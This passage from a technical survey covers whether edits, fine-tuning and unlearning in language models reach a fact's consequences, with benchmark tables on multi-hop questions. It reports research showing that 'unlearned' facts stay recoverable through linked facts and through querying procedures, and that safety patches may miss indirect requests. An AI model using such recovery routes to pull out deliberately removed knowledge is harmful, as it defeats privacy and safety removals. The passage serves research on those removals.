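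This remedy is practical because the model writes the consequences, so people don't have to list them. For the football patch, it could write that Messi plays in Major League Soccer and that Inter Miami's squad includes him. But like training on reversed text, the remedy works largely by turning implied cases into training examples, so a consequence the model overlooks may remain uncorrected. Any errors in its inferences would also enter the training data.

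In a small additional experiment, Lampinen and colleagues tested a procedure instead of facts, using invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, somewhat like taking a derivative. Prompting worked better than fine-tuning when there were only a few examples, but fine-tuning improved as the number grew. With more examples, the fine-tuned model did about as well on combinations of rules it hadn't seen in training as on new examples of the combinations it had. This is more encouraging for behavioural patches than the results on facts, although a mathematical rule is much more exact than a rule about deception.

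Adding comments that identified the type of each expression helped after eight training examples, but only when the comment came before the answer. This suggests the comments worked as a short chain of thought while the model answered, rather than by changing what it had learned. Comments written by a language model did not help.

### Retrieving the original text

Writing out inferences requires a person or model to guess which consequences will matter. A system can avoid this guess by keeping the original text and putting it back into the prompt when needed. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with small models trained from scratch. The title comes from old experiments in which rats that had explored a maze when they were not hungry could later go straight to the food they had passed.

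One experiment trained models on codebooks that each mapped 40 input symbols to output symbols. The training data included the full definitions and many exercises in encoding messages, but for some codebooks the exercises never used certain entries. The models could recite those entries and could use them when the definition was in the prompt, but they scored close to zero when they had to encode a message with those entries from memory.

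Experiments on reversing facts gave the same result. Researchers trained models on 20,000 facts in one direction and on 19,800 of them in the reverse direction as well. The models still failed on the reversed form of the other 200.

Putting the relevant document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones, largely solved both the reversal and codebook problems. But the models had to learn to use such documents from training texts that contained both a fact and its use. Without those texts, accuracy reached only about 12% on the withheld reversals and 6% on the unused codebook entries. In a maze task, retrieval helped the models reach objects that had never been their goal, but their performance was still far from perfect.

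These figures measure what retrieval can achieve under ideal conditions, because Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues supplied a relevant document every time. A working system has to find that document itself. For example, Mitchell and colleagues' system, which stores edits in a list outside the model, has to match the question "In which league does Messi play?" to the football patch, which mentions only his club.

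### The form of the request

A model can fail to combine a fact with others because it cannot retrieve the fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found that retrieval can depend on details as small as a colon. They fine-tuned small models in two stages, using invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, they trained one copy of a model on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B". They trained another copy on the same facts in five forms, including a question, a line of dialogue and "Capital of A: B". In the second stage, they trained both copies on the same new facts, written only as statements.

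The table shows the results on the new facts for Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights. The last three requests in the table appeared in neither stage of training.

| Request | First stage used statements only | First stage used five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| "The capital of X:" | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9% | 16.5% |

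When tested on the original statement, both copies had learned the facts equally well. Accuracy stayed at zero even with four times as much training in the second stage. Ending the request with "is" instead of a colon, so that it read "- Capital of X is", raised accuracy to 94.8%. The fact was in the weights, but the model failed to retrieve it because the last few words of the request differed from those in training.

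Varying the form of a small share of the facts corrected most of this. In another experiment, Jang and colleagues left the five-form lessons out of the first stage and wrote 5% of the new facts in the five forms during the second. They then tested the model on other new facts, which it had seen only as statements. Accuracy rose from 0.0% to 38.1% on "- Capital of X:" and from 2.4% to 71.8% on "The capital of X:". When the same share of facts was instead reworded as other plain statements, accuracy was only 0.3% and 6.2%. With 20% of the facts in the five forms, it was 74.4% and 88.0%.

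The model learned a way of retrieving facts that also worked on facts it had never seen in those forms. First-stage training on currencies worked almost as well as training on capitals, and even training on wrong capitals raised the two scores to 63.9% and 72.4%. A developer who trains a model on varied requests about some patched facts can therefore help it use all of them. If the model fails on one wording in testing, it may still have learned the patched fact.

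The effect is probably smaller in the models people use. A version of Qwen with 1.5 billion weights scored 60.3% on "- Capital of X:" without the five-form lessons, and chat models have been trained on far more kinds of request. The improvement was also uneven, as the possessive form in the table shows.

### Chain of thought as a repair

An obvious objection to all these findings is that they concern answers given without written reasoning, which current models rarely need to give because reasoning models write a long chain of thought first. Good evidence supports this objection. The fine-tuned models that could not say where Russ's spouse was born did well once they could first write that Russ is married to Hay. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 96.8% of questions with two to four hops when it could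 reason in writing.

Written reasoning works because it divides the question into steps that match the training. The model first writes that Messi's club is Inter Miami, a fact it learned in that direction. With the club's name in its context, it can then recall the league, again in the direction it learned. It can also restate a request in the wording it learned the fact in, which was enough to restore most of the missing capitals.

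Chain-of-thought reasoning helps less the more individual steps a model gets wrong. *Omanic* (2026), a test of multi-hop reasoning, groups questions by how many of their steps a model gets wrong when asked about each one separately. With three wrong steps, the gain from a chain of thought was about zero. If a patch has not changed the first step and the model still answers Paris Saint-Germain, careful reasoning will lead it to the French league.

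How a model learned to reason also seems to affect how well it combines facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) compares a model trained by reinforcement learning on whether its answers were right with one trained to imitate written reasoning. The two models did about equally well on the single facts but differed by 47 percentage points in combining them. The comparison is correlational, so other differences between the models could account for part of the gap. Still, it is a reason not to treat all models that write out their reasoning as equally reliable.

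A more basic limit is that the model has to recognise that another step is needed. The wording of the questions about Russ's spouse and Messi's league sets out the steps, but many requests that a behavioural patch should cover do not. When the user in the contract example asks how to set a computer's clock back, a model that reasons only about the computer's settings may give correct instructions without considering that signing software may take its date from the clock. The model may be able to state that fact, and it may refuse direct requests to falsify dates, but the user's question doesn't prompt it to connect the two. High scores on two-hop questions are therefore weak evidence that reasoning will extend a safety fix to cases like this one.

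### Silent reasoning in recent models

Silent reasoning still matters because a model cannot write out every inference behind every sentence. It has also improved considerably. Greenblatt wrote questions that joined unrelated facts, such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died, and chose them so that guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Some tests added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question as filler, which gave the model more computation without written reasoning. The table shows the best results for three models.

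| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Without filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% and 18%. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini results are somewhat uncertain because Google does not let users turn off the model's reasoning, so Greenblatt had to suppress it indirectly. He estimated a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

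The difficulty comes more from the dependence between steps than from recalling several facts at once. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time when asked to add two numbers it could recall independently, such as an atomic number and an age at death. In a two-hop question, it cannot start the second lookup until it has the result of the first.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, found a similar limit in recent open models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families. They used chains of real facts, removed those with obvious shortcuts, and confirmed beforehand that each model knew every fact in a chain. With reasoning off, the models correctly answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, but at most 12% of questions with four or more hops.

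The same models did far better when the prompt stated the facts. The names were invented, so the models couldn't answer from memory, and the prompt also contained 16 other chains of facts. The models still correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of those with three hops. Longer chains remained hard, and Kimi's accuracy fell from 81% at four hops to 29% at six.

Smaller models can fail much sooner. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt gave three people's birth years, then said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of one of these other people, no model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. *Composition Collapse* reports that Qwen2.5-7B failed 88.9% of combined questions even though the facts were in its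 prompt and it had answered the separate parts correctly. With enough training of the right kind, models learn to combine facts in a prompt, but developers should check that a model can do this before relying on it.

As of late 2026, strong models can often combine two familiar facts without writing out the steps, sometimes three, and almost never four. These measurements all use facts that appeared many times in the models' original training. A patch adds a fact that appears only in the developer's examples. The closest evidence for that case is still Llama 3 8B's score of 20% on combining one new fact with one old one. Larger recent models may do better, but their scores on familiar facts do not establish this.

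## Tests of edited models on the consequences of an edit

Knowledge editing usually has to replace an answer the model already gives, unlike most of the experiments with invented people. Since 2023 researchers have tested editing methods on the consequences of an edit as well as on the edited fact. Edited models usually repeat the new fact, but they get its consequences right anywhere from almost never to most of the time, depending on the method and on how plausible the edit is.

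### How the main editing methods work

A language model processes text in a stack of layers. A list of numbers that represents the text so far enters each layer, the layer multiplies it by large tables of weights, and a new list comes out. ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, treats one of these tables, W, as a memory in which an input list k retrieves an output list v. For the football patch, the procedure has four steps:

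1. Choose a layer that seems to matter for recalling facts about a subject.
2. Record k, the list that enters the table when the model reads "Lionel Messi".
3. Search for an output v that would make the model continue "Lionel Messi's club is" with "Inter Miami".
4. Replace W with W′ = W + (v − Wk)cᵀ / (cᵀk).

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. The program computes the list c from k and a sample of ordinary text, so that other inputs to the layer give nearly the same outputs as before. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, called a rank-one matrix. As with fine-tuning, nothing in the calculation refers to Messi's league.

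MEMIT extends ROME to thousands of facts. It computes the change needed for each fact, then spreads all the changes over several layers at once. AlphaEdit, a later method, restricts the change to directions that do not affect a sample of other facts.

MEND calculates how ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact would change the model's weights, and a second network rewrites that change before it is applied. The second network is trained beforehand on sample edits, along with reworded prompts whose answers should change and unrelated facts that should stay the same.

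The simplest alternative is to give the model the new fact in its prompt. Cohen and colleagues did this with a sentence beginning "Imagine that".

### Six tests of a single edit

RippleEdits, Cohen and colleagues' set of tests, contains 2,000 recent changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts. It also contains 2,000 false edits, such as one that makes London the capital of France. Half of the false edits concern subjects sampled from across the database and half popular ones. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 questions on facts within two steps of the edited fact.

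The table shows how the six kinds of question apply to the edit that gives Prince a false brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column shows how often GPT-2 answered each kind correctly after MEMIT edits to popular subjects.

| Criterion | Question after the edit | Right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince | 6.7% |
| Compositionality I | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | Carminowe's profession | 45.2% |
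| Compositionality II | Who is the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe, because Prince founded it | 21.2% |
| Subject aliasing | Who is Prince Roger Nelson's sibling? | Carminowe | 100% |
| Preservation | Who is Prince's sibling, apart from Carminowe? | Tyka Nelson | 100% |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The same woman as before | 24.3% |

Before scoring a model, Cohen and colleagues removed every edit that the model failed to repeat and every question whose original answer it had not known. A low score therefore cannot come from an edit that the model failed to repeat. Because of this filter, different editing methods are also tested on somewhat different questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns of this in its own rerun, where the scores are based on 18 to 99 edits.

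Across models and methods, average scores for weight edits ranged from 38% to 66%. Even these averages overstate how well the edits worked. The column above averages 49.6% only because two of the six criteria reached 100%, and one of those two merely tests the edited fact under another name.

Logical generalization depended heavily on how popular the edited subject was. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, scored 53.8% after ROME edits to randomly sampled subjects and 5.5% after edits to popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular subjects have more related facts, so editing one requires more changes.

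Putting the fact in the prompt worked better, beating ROME by an average of more than 10 points on GPT-NeoX and 29 points on LLaMA, two larger open models. But logical generalization for popular subjects remained hard, and GPT-3 scored only 31.0% on it with the fact in its prompt. In a sample of these questions, GPT-3 answered "unknown" or something similar 49% of the time.

When an edited model failed, it usually gave a new answer rather than its old one. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures for each of six combinations of model and method, and at least 68% were new answers in every combination. After ROME edits to LLaMA, 20.5% of the failures repeated the old answer, 45% were answers like "unknown", and 34.5% were wrong or unrelated text. So the edits do affect related facts, but often without producing the right answer. The "unknown" answers are hard to judge, because after a false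 edit they may be the most sensible reply.

### Questions that chain several facts

*MQUAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edited models with questions that take two to four facts to answer. Some of the edits were generated at random, and others came from real changes to Wikidata between April 2021 and April 2023, nearly all of them changes of officeholder. In one random case, the edits make James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and move the University of Glasgow's headquarters to Beijing. Watt worked for that university, so the edited model should answer "Beijing" when asked in which city the employer of WALL-E's creator has its headquarters.

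The test includes only chains in which GPT-J could state every unedited fact. Each question is asked in three wordings and counts as correct if the model answers at least one of them correctly. The first row of the table gives the unedited model's accuracy, measured against the original answers.

| Method on GPT-J | Made-up edits: recall | Multi-hop | With chain of thought | Real edits: recall | Multi-hop | With chain of thought |
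|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 40.5% | 39.5% | – | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| MEND | 73.2% | 8.0% | 11.7% | 99.0% | 16.0% | 38.2% |
| ROME | 88.3% | 7.4% | 19.9% | 100% | 0.3% | 11.3% |
| MEMIT | 96.2% | 7.0% | 11.8% | 100% | 0.3% | 4.8% |

Missing facts explain little of this, because after MEMIT edits GPT-J could state every fact in the chain, old and new, in 91.3% of the made-up cases and 98.9% of the real ones. GPT-J could chain its own familiar facts less than half the time (first row), so a score of 7.0% should be compared with 40.5%, not 100%.

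Chain-of-thought prompting recovered some of the lost accuracy. The best result was for MEND on real edits, where accuracy rose from 16.0% to 38.2%, within nine points of the unedited model. MEMIT gained less than five points on the same questions. Zhong and colleagues suspect that MEND is particularly good at editing relations such as "head of state".

The same paper also tests MeLLo, a system that leaves the weights unchanged and keeps the edits in a list. MeLLo prompts the model to split a question into simpler ones and answer the first. It then retrieves the closest edit from the list, and the model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer and, if so, corrects the answer. MeLLo repeats this for each remaining question. With MeLLo, GPT-J answered 85.9% of the real-edit questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for the best weight-editing method. When the list held all 1,868 cases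 at once, GPT-J's accuracy dropped to 30.7%, but a stronger OpenAI model answered 85.5% correctly.

### Editing the consequences as well

Another option is to write the consequences into the weights along with the fact. Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) did this in *K-Edit* by looking up facts about the new object in a database and turning them into further edits. After editing the model to name Rishi Sunak as prime minister, they also edited it to complete "The spouse of the United Kingdom Prime Minister is" with "Akshata Murty". With MEMIT as the editing method, GPT-J's accuracy on made-up multi-hop questions rose from 8.1% to 14.5%.

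They then removed from the extra edits every link that a test question used. Accuracy was still 11.5%, so about half of the gain, only a little over three percentage points, carried over to consequences that the edits didn't include.

In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) generated the extra edits from rules. They searched Wikidata for regularities, asked a language model which ones generally hold, and applied those to each edit. With MEMIT as the editing method, logical generalization in Llama 3 8B rose from 18.6% to 58.7% on RippleEdits. Recall of the edited fact fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles several edits to the same subject badly. A corrected version of MEMIT avoided most of that loss.

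One of their rules is that if Carol is Alice's father, then Carol's spouse is Alice's mother. This is often true, but it does not necessarily follow, because people remarry. A developer who uses such rules to add consequences to a model will sometimes add an error, and a test that relies on the same kind of rule will count that error as a success.

### Comparisons from 2026

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) used mined rules to write the test questions in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. The largest gap they report between edited facts and entailed facts was 24 points, for a fine-tuned GPT-2 model whose answers scored 24.6 out of 100 for word overlap on the edited facts and 0.5 on the entailed facts.

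This is weak evidence about carry-over. The models date from 2019, and a score of 24.6 on the edits means that most edits barely worked. Another editing method scored 14.3 on the consequences but only 1.3 on the edits, which suggests that the questions about consequences partly measure something other than the spread of an edit. Many of the rules are also only tendencies, such as the one by which Valerie Hobson's husband must become Australian because an edit has made her Australian.

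*On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (Singh, August 2026) reports a more informative comparison. Singh gave every method the same 100 RippleEdits edits and confirmed that each edit had been applied. In the table, propagation is accuracy on facts that should change, and preservation is accuracy on facts that should stay the same. The retrieval system finds the stored edit and puts it in the prompt. WISE keeps its edits in a separate set of weights and determines for each question whether to use them.

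| Method | GPT-J: propagation | GPT-J: preservation | Qwen2.5-7B: propagation | Qwen2.5-7B: preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.6% | 17.0% | 4.3% | 37.2% |
| Retrieval | 45.7% | 27.6% | 45.3% | 40.8% |
| WISE | 47.7% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 32.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 17.0% | 8.2% | 20.6% | 9.3% |
| ROME | 16.6% | 6.3% | 16.5% | 10.7% |

Across all questions, retrieval scored highest on both models, at 39.6% and 43.8%, while ROME scored 13.1% and 14.5%. WISE was slightly ahead on propagation in GPT-J but damaged facts that should not have changed. Singh did not test MEMIT. The unedited models' low preservation scores suggest that many questions concerned facts the models had never learned, so these figures are not comparable with those of Cohen and colleagues. The figures do show over-reach, since ROME cut Qwen's preservation score from 37.2% to 10.7% while Qwen learned only a sixth of the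 consequences.

After 25 edits in a row with ROME, GPT-2 XL had lost both the earlier edits and the unrelated facts that Singh checked. MEMIT did not have this problem in the same test on GPT-J.

Other editing tests may not detect over-reach at all. For 1,689 questions from three of them, including the counterfactual part of MQuAKE, Singh tried every action available to a system that stores its edits outside the weights. No question required the system to ignore its stored edits to answer correctly, because every question concerned an edited fact. A system could therefore apply its edits to everything without losing points on such a test.

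### Background stories in place of isolated facts

In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) argue that models fail to use edits because training presents each edit as an isolated statement. To teach a model that a company has a new chief executive, they had another model write a short story explaining the change. The model being trained then listed related facts it had already learned and wrote questions that combined them with the new fact, such as what slogan the new executive's company uses.

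A copy of the model answered these questions with the story in its prompt. The researchers trained the original to give the same answers without the story, by minimizing

KL( p(r | c, q) ‖ p′(r | q) ),

where q is the question, r a response and c the story. The quantity KL measures how far the trained model's probabilities p′ differ from those of the copy, p, and is zero when they match.

The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-32B on multi-hop questions when it answered without reasoning first. The realistic updates are about officials, company heads and headquarters, and the new officeholders are invented people. The made-up edits come from MQuAKE.

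| Method | Realistic updates | Made-up edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 3.0% | 11.7% |
| MEMIT | 3.6% | 12.8% |
| AlphaEdit | 4.3% | 17.6% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions about the fact | 86.5% | 23.7% |
| Story, with direct questions | 88.7% | 36.0% |
| Story, with multi-hop questions | 93.8% | 89.0% |

The full method's gain on made-up edits comes mostly from training on multi-hop questions, much as training on reversed text helped models with reversed facts. The stories also help. When the researchers replaced them with bare facts, the copy that produced the training answers often treated the edit as a pretence, writing in its reasoning that it had to accept the user's fact although it conflicted with reality, and the trained model learned to treat the edit the same way.

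The most surprising result is in the fourth row, where plain fine-tuning on reworded questions about each new fact carried over to 86.5% of the multi-hop questions about realistic updates. Llama 3 8B reached only about 20% in Balesni and colleagues' comparable test. The two tests used different questions, so model size may not explain the whole gap, but the Llama figure is clearly too low an estimate for at least some patches to larger models.

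Reasoning in writing before answering had helped GPT-J, but it removed most of the effect of weight edits in Qwen3. On realistic updates, Qwen3 edited with AlphaEdit recalled 63.2% of reworded edits when it answered directly and 13.5% when it reasoned first. Recall of fine-tuned facts after reasoning was 97.7%. Developers who edit a reasoning model therefore need to test it with reasoning switched on.

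Even under the story method, a model trained on answers without reasoning did worse on made-up edits when it reasoned before answering. Its accuracy on multi-hop questions about these edits fell from 89.0% to 43.6%. In one case it stated the edit that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labeled it fictional, and reverted to the information from before the edit. Including reasoning in the training answers raised accuracy to 83.0%.

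### Edits with no settled consequences

These tests may be unfair, since a model that calls a false edit fictional is arguably right. Hase and colleagues object that almost all of the tests change true facts into false ones without specifying where the new information came from. For example, a test may edit a model to place the Space Needle in London without specifying whether someone moved it, built a copy or made a mistake, and the right answers to further questions depend on which of these happened.

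*EVEDIT* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) states the objection formally. A tester has to choose which of the model's old facts to hold fixed. Let A be those facts and E the edit. The consequences of the edit are whatever follows from A and E together. If A is empty, almost nothing follows except rewordings of E. If A contains every old fact that E does not directly contradict, a false edit can lead to contradictions.

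Liu and colleagues give the example of an edit that places one city near another city in a different country. The edit could mean that either city has changed country, depending on which one is assumed to have stayed in its own. When they put edits like this in a prompt, models became less certain which country the first city was in, and the drop appeared larger in models that reason better.

RippleEdits has the same difficulty. In the worked example of Cohen and colleagues, giving Prince a new brother, Carminowe, must leave Prince's mother unchanged. But under one of the rules they describe for generating questions, siblings have the same mother, so Carminowe's mother would also be Prince's. Both answers are defensible, since brothers can share a mother or be half-brothers with different mothers.

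Liu and colleagues recommend describing an event instead of stating only a fact. A report that Messi left Paris for Miami in the summer of 2023 shows that he changed clubs and that Paris is still the right answer for 2022. In their tests, models answered related questions with more certainty when the prompt described an event than when it gave only the fact. The tests also included questions that can't be answered from the event, for which the right response is "I don't know".

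False edits may also make some tests too easy. Hase and colleagues cite earlier work in which inserting a falsehood was easier than correcting a model's mistake, so recall scores on false edits may overstate how well the methods would repair real errors.

### Consequences that are only likely

The other complaint about fairness is that some tested consequences are merely probable. Hase and colleagues dealt with this by building a small world in which they could calculate the probabilities. They trained a model with 83 million weights on sentences about 100,000 facts, in which some properties depend on others. A person's education, for example, affects their likely occupation:

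P(job | person) = Σ P(job | school) × P(school | person),

where the sum runs over all schools. An edit that makes one school nearly certain therefore makes that school's most common job the best guess.

In one test, the researchers edited a model to change which university Grace Stone Coates attended. According to the formula, this changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not give the new answer. Across the edits that should have changed a dependent fact like this one, the model learned every edited fact, but its accuracy on the dependent facts fell from 97% to 1%.

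That 1% probably overstates the failure, because the formula leaves out the training sentences that directly stated a person's job. Someone who had read many times that Coates was a producer could reasonably keep believing it after learning that she had attended a different university.

The same experiment also tested strict logic. A model should give the same probability to a statement and to the claim that the statement is true. The average error on this test rose from 0.40 before editing to 0.52 after it. But the error was already very large before editing, and the researchers concluded that the model had never learned what words like "true", "not" and "or" mean. Its failures on this test are therefore weak evidence about the effects of editing.

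### How much of the gap is left

None of these studies gives a separate score for the strictly entailed questions in RippleEdits. Dong and colleagues came closest. They suspected that models were failing because some linking fact they had learned differed from the one in Wikidata, so the team kept only the questions that a model could answer from what it had already learned. Llama 3 8B's score on logical generalization rose only from 19.3% to 19.5%. Stating the linking fact in the prompt raised it to 33.1%. Their questions still mix rules that always hold with rules that usually hold, so some of the answers marked wrong may be reasonable.

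The real edits in MQuAKE avoid both objections. They are true, and their consequences follow logically once the other facts in the chain are fixed. For example, if Sunak is prime minister, whoever is married to him is married to the prime minister. The gap between recalling an edit and answering questions that depend on it was as wide here as in any other test. GPT-J recalled all the edits made by ROME and MEMIT but answered only 0.3% of the multi-hop questions correctly, and weight editors did little better on the realistic updates to Qwen3.

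Indeterminate questions also cannot explain why the same model does much better when the fact is in its prompt. On logical generalization for popular subjects, LLaMA scored 22.0% after ROME edits and 57.2% with the fact in context. Questions with no right answers should have lowered both scores. The filter left slightly different questions for the two scores, but Singh found that retrieval did much better than ROME on identical edits.

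The objection has more force for fine-tuning. Fine-tuned Qwen3 did far better on realistic updates than on made-up ones, so tests that use only false edits can make ordinary training look much worse than it is. Some of that difference arose because questions about the made-up updates could depend on as many as four edits at once. On realistic updates, the fine-tuned model recalled every new fact but still missed about one in seven multi-hop questions. It missed nearly two in three of the questions that needed two or three new facts together.

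## Tests of whether removed knowledge can still be inferred

After a fact is removed from a model, nobody should be able to infer it from the facts that remain. Testers of unlearning therefore look for remaining facts that imply the removed one, whereas testers of editing look for consequences of the new fact that the model failed to pick up.

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, is fine-tuning in reverse. It changes the weights to raise the loss L on text that states the unwanted fact, which makes that text less probable. Negative preference optimization, or NPO, has the same aim but measures the change against the original model, which makes training more stable. Developers often add ordinary training on facts they want to keep. None of these steps involves finding other facts that imply the deleted one.

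### Routes back to a deleted fact

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, illustrate the problem with an invented family. Suppose a model knows six facts about its members:

1. Camila's child is Wyatt.
2. Wyatt's mother is Camila.
3. Wyatt's father is Xavier.
4. Xavier's child is Wyatt.
5. Camila's husband is Xavier.
6. Xavier's wife is Camila.

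After a developer deletes fact 1, it can still be inferred from fact 2 alone. It can also be inferred by combining either fact linking Wyatt to Xavier (3 or 4) with either fact linking Xavier to Camila (5 or 6), which makes four more routes. To close all five, the developer must delete three more facts: fact 2, and either both 3 and 4 or both 5 and 6.

The four routes through Xavier make the conclusion likely but not certain, because Wyatt could be Camila's stepson. When the aim is to protect someone's privacy, though, a likely conclusion may do as much harm as a proven one.

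Fact 2 is fact 1 in reverse. The reversal experiments suggest that a model can store the two directions of a fact separately, so training against one may leave the other in place. *GONE* (2026), a set of unlearning tests, includes questions that test the reverse direction.

Deep unlearning means removing enough facts that the target fact no longer follows from the rest. If K is the set of facts the model knows, U the set removed and R a set of rules, the target must lie outside Ω(K∖U, R), the set of all facts that follow from the remaining ones under those rules. Superficial unlearning removes only the target. Suppression is weaker still, because it stops the model from giving the direct answer but may leave the fact in the weights. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, calls suppression the more pragmatic choice, since complete removal is hard to guarantee and can harm the rest of the model.

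Wu and colleagues tested four unlearning methods on four models with up to 8 billion weights. They first taught the models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, then removed 55 of the family facts, one at a time. Gradient ascent could remove a target fact alone with little other damage. Deep unlearning, which also prevents the target from being inferred from other facts, could require removing more than ten facts for a single target. Methods that removed at least 80% of the necessary facts kept at most 77% of the others, a result achieved by gradient ascent on Llama 2. Even removing 80% may not be enough, because the target can still be inferred if any one set of remaining facts implies it.

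The test may be somewhat too strict. Two of the ten rules that Wu and colleagues print for the relation "child" count a child's spouse as another child. If the test used these rules as printed, it required some removals that are not logically necessary.

Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, studied real facts, where the inferences are usually less strict. They unlearned 200 facts in each of two models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and asked the models about connected facts. A stronger model then judged how well the facts each model still affirmed supported the unlearned ones. Counting this support lowered the measured success of unlearning by at least 20% in most settings, and by over 30% in more than half. In one case, a model had become unsure that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but still affirmed that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties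 and that this company owned the building. Models that kept most neighbouring facts also tended to keep those that supported the unlearned ones.

### Questions that depend on a deleted fact

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Breaking Chains*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2024) asked questions whose answers depend on the deleted fact. After unlearning who runs Tesla, for example, a model should not be able to answer where Tesla's chief executive was born.

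The experiment used the original, unedited facts from the MQuAKE editing test and deleted about 520 of them from the models. Most of the multi-hop questions used one deleted fact. The table shows how often the right answer was the model's top prediction. Both deletion methods included training on facts to be kept, because the models collapsed without it.

| Model | Deleted facts | Multi-hop questions that use them | Multi-hop questions on kept facts |
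|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 99.2% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| After gradient ascent | 66.8% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| After NPO | 66.8% | 90.0% | 95.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, before | 89.1% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| After gradient ascent | 34.9% | 80.9% | 85.3% |
| After NPO | 36.6% | 88.5% | 90.2% |

The Llama results are weak evidence because the model retained two-thirds of the facts that were supposed to be removed. Phi lost most of them, yet its multi-hop accuracy barely fell or even rose. When Phi had to write out its answers, its scores fell by nearly half, but they fell almost as much on questions about facts it was meant to keep, which suggests general damage.

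A right answer also does not prove that the model used the deleted fact. In one example from Choi and colleagues, the original model named the wrong country but still gave the right continent.

Choi and colleagues' remedy splits each question into simple ones and has the original model answer them. If the unlearned model assigns any of those answers a very low probability, the system refuses to reply. This reduced Llama's multi-hop score after NPO from 90.0% to 7.4%, but also lowered its score on kept facts from 95.4% to 86.2%. The remedy is a form of suppression, since the system has to keep the original model, which still contains the removed facts. They accept this, and leave open how many linked facts a developer should remove.

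### Recovery through different kinds of reasoning

*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) presents a broader test, which covers six unlearning methods and three models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Its questions require chaining facts together and other forms of reasoning, such as ruling out alternatives or rejecting a claim because something it implies is false.

Methods that worked on one form of question did not reliably work on another. One method calculates how extra training on the unwanted facts would change the weights, then subtracts that change. It reduced Llama's accuracy by 63.5% on chains but by only 27.6% on questions that work backwards. Two other methods improved Llama's performance on some kinds of question.

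Qian and colleagues then tried to recover answers that the models had stopped giving. They used three general procedures that change the method of querying the model or storing its weights, without supplying the missing facts. The table shows recovery rates averaged over the three models and three procedures.

| Unlearning method | Single-hop questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 60% | 65% |
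| NPO | 51% | 53% |
| Subtracting a weight change (task vector) | 34% | 40% |
| Disrupting internal activity (RMU) | 41% | 44% |
| Targeting the first words of an answer (PALU) | 22% | 32% |
| Shifting attention away from key words (AS) | 63% | 59% |

Answers to multi-hop questions were easier to recover than answers to single-hop questions in 40 of the 54 comparisons, though usually by a modest margin. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning mostly blocks direct recall and leaves the underlying network of facts intact. Guessing may explain part of the difference, because some multi-hop questions ask for a continent or offer only a few options. The high recovery rates for single-hop questions still show that many of the facts targeted for deletion remained in the weights.

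No method did well on every measure. On Llama, PALU allowed the fewest answers to be recovered, at most 13%, but the model kept only half of its score on a general reasoning test. RMU preserved 99% of that score, but up to 76% of the answers were recovered.

### Severing the supporting facts

If supporting facts keep a deleted fact within reach, a developer can try to remove them too. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, a paper from September 2026, describe a method called DUMIC that does this in three stages:

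1. It searches for chains of facts that connect the two ends of the target. It asks the model about related people and things, and also reads possible names from the model's internal activity, since some never appear in its answers.
2. Another model checks whether each chain really supports the target.
3. A standard algorithm chooses the cheapest set of facts whose removal breaks every chain found. The cost of a fact is the model's confidence in it.

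A model can infer that Ron and Ginny are siblings if it knows that Arthur is the father of both. Wang and colleagues used an ordinary unlearning method to remove a target fact together with other chosen facts. They tested this on 100 facts per model about characters in the Harry Potter books.

The table gives the results for unlearning with NPO. The route score measures how far unlearning weakened the chains that support a target. A score of 1 means that it broke them all. The other columns show how many neighbouring facts the model answered as before.

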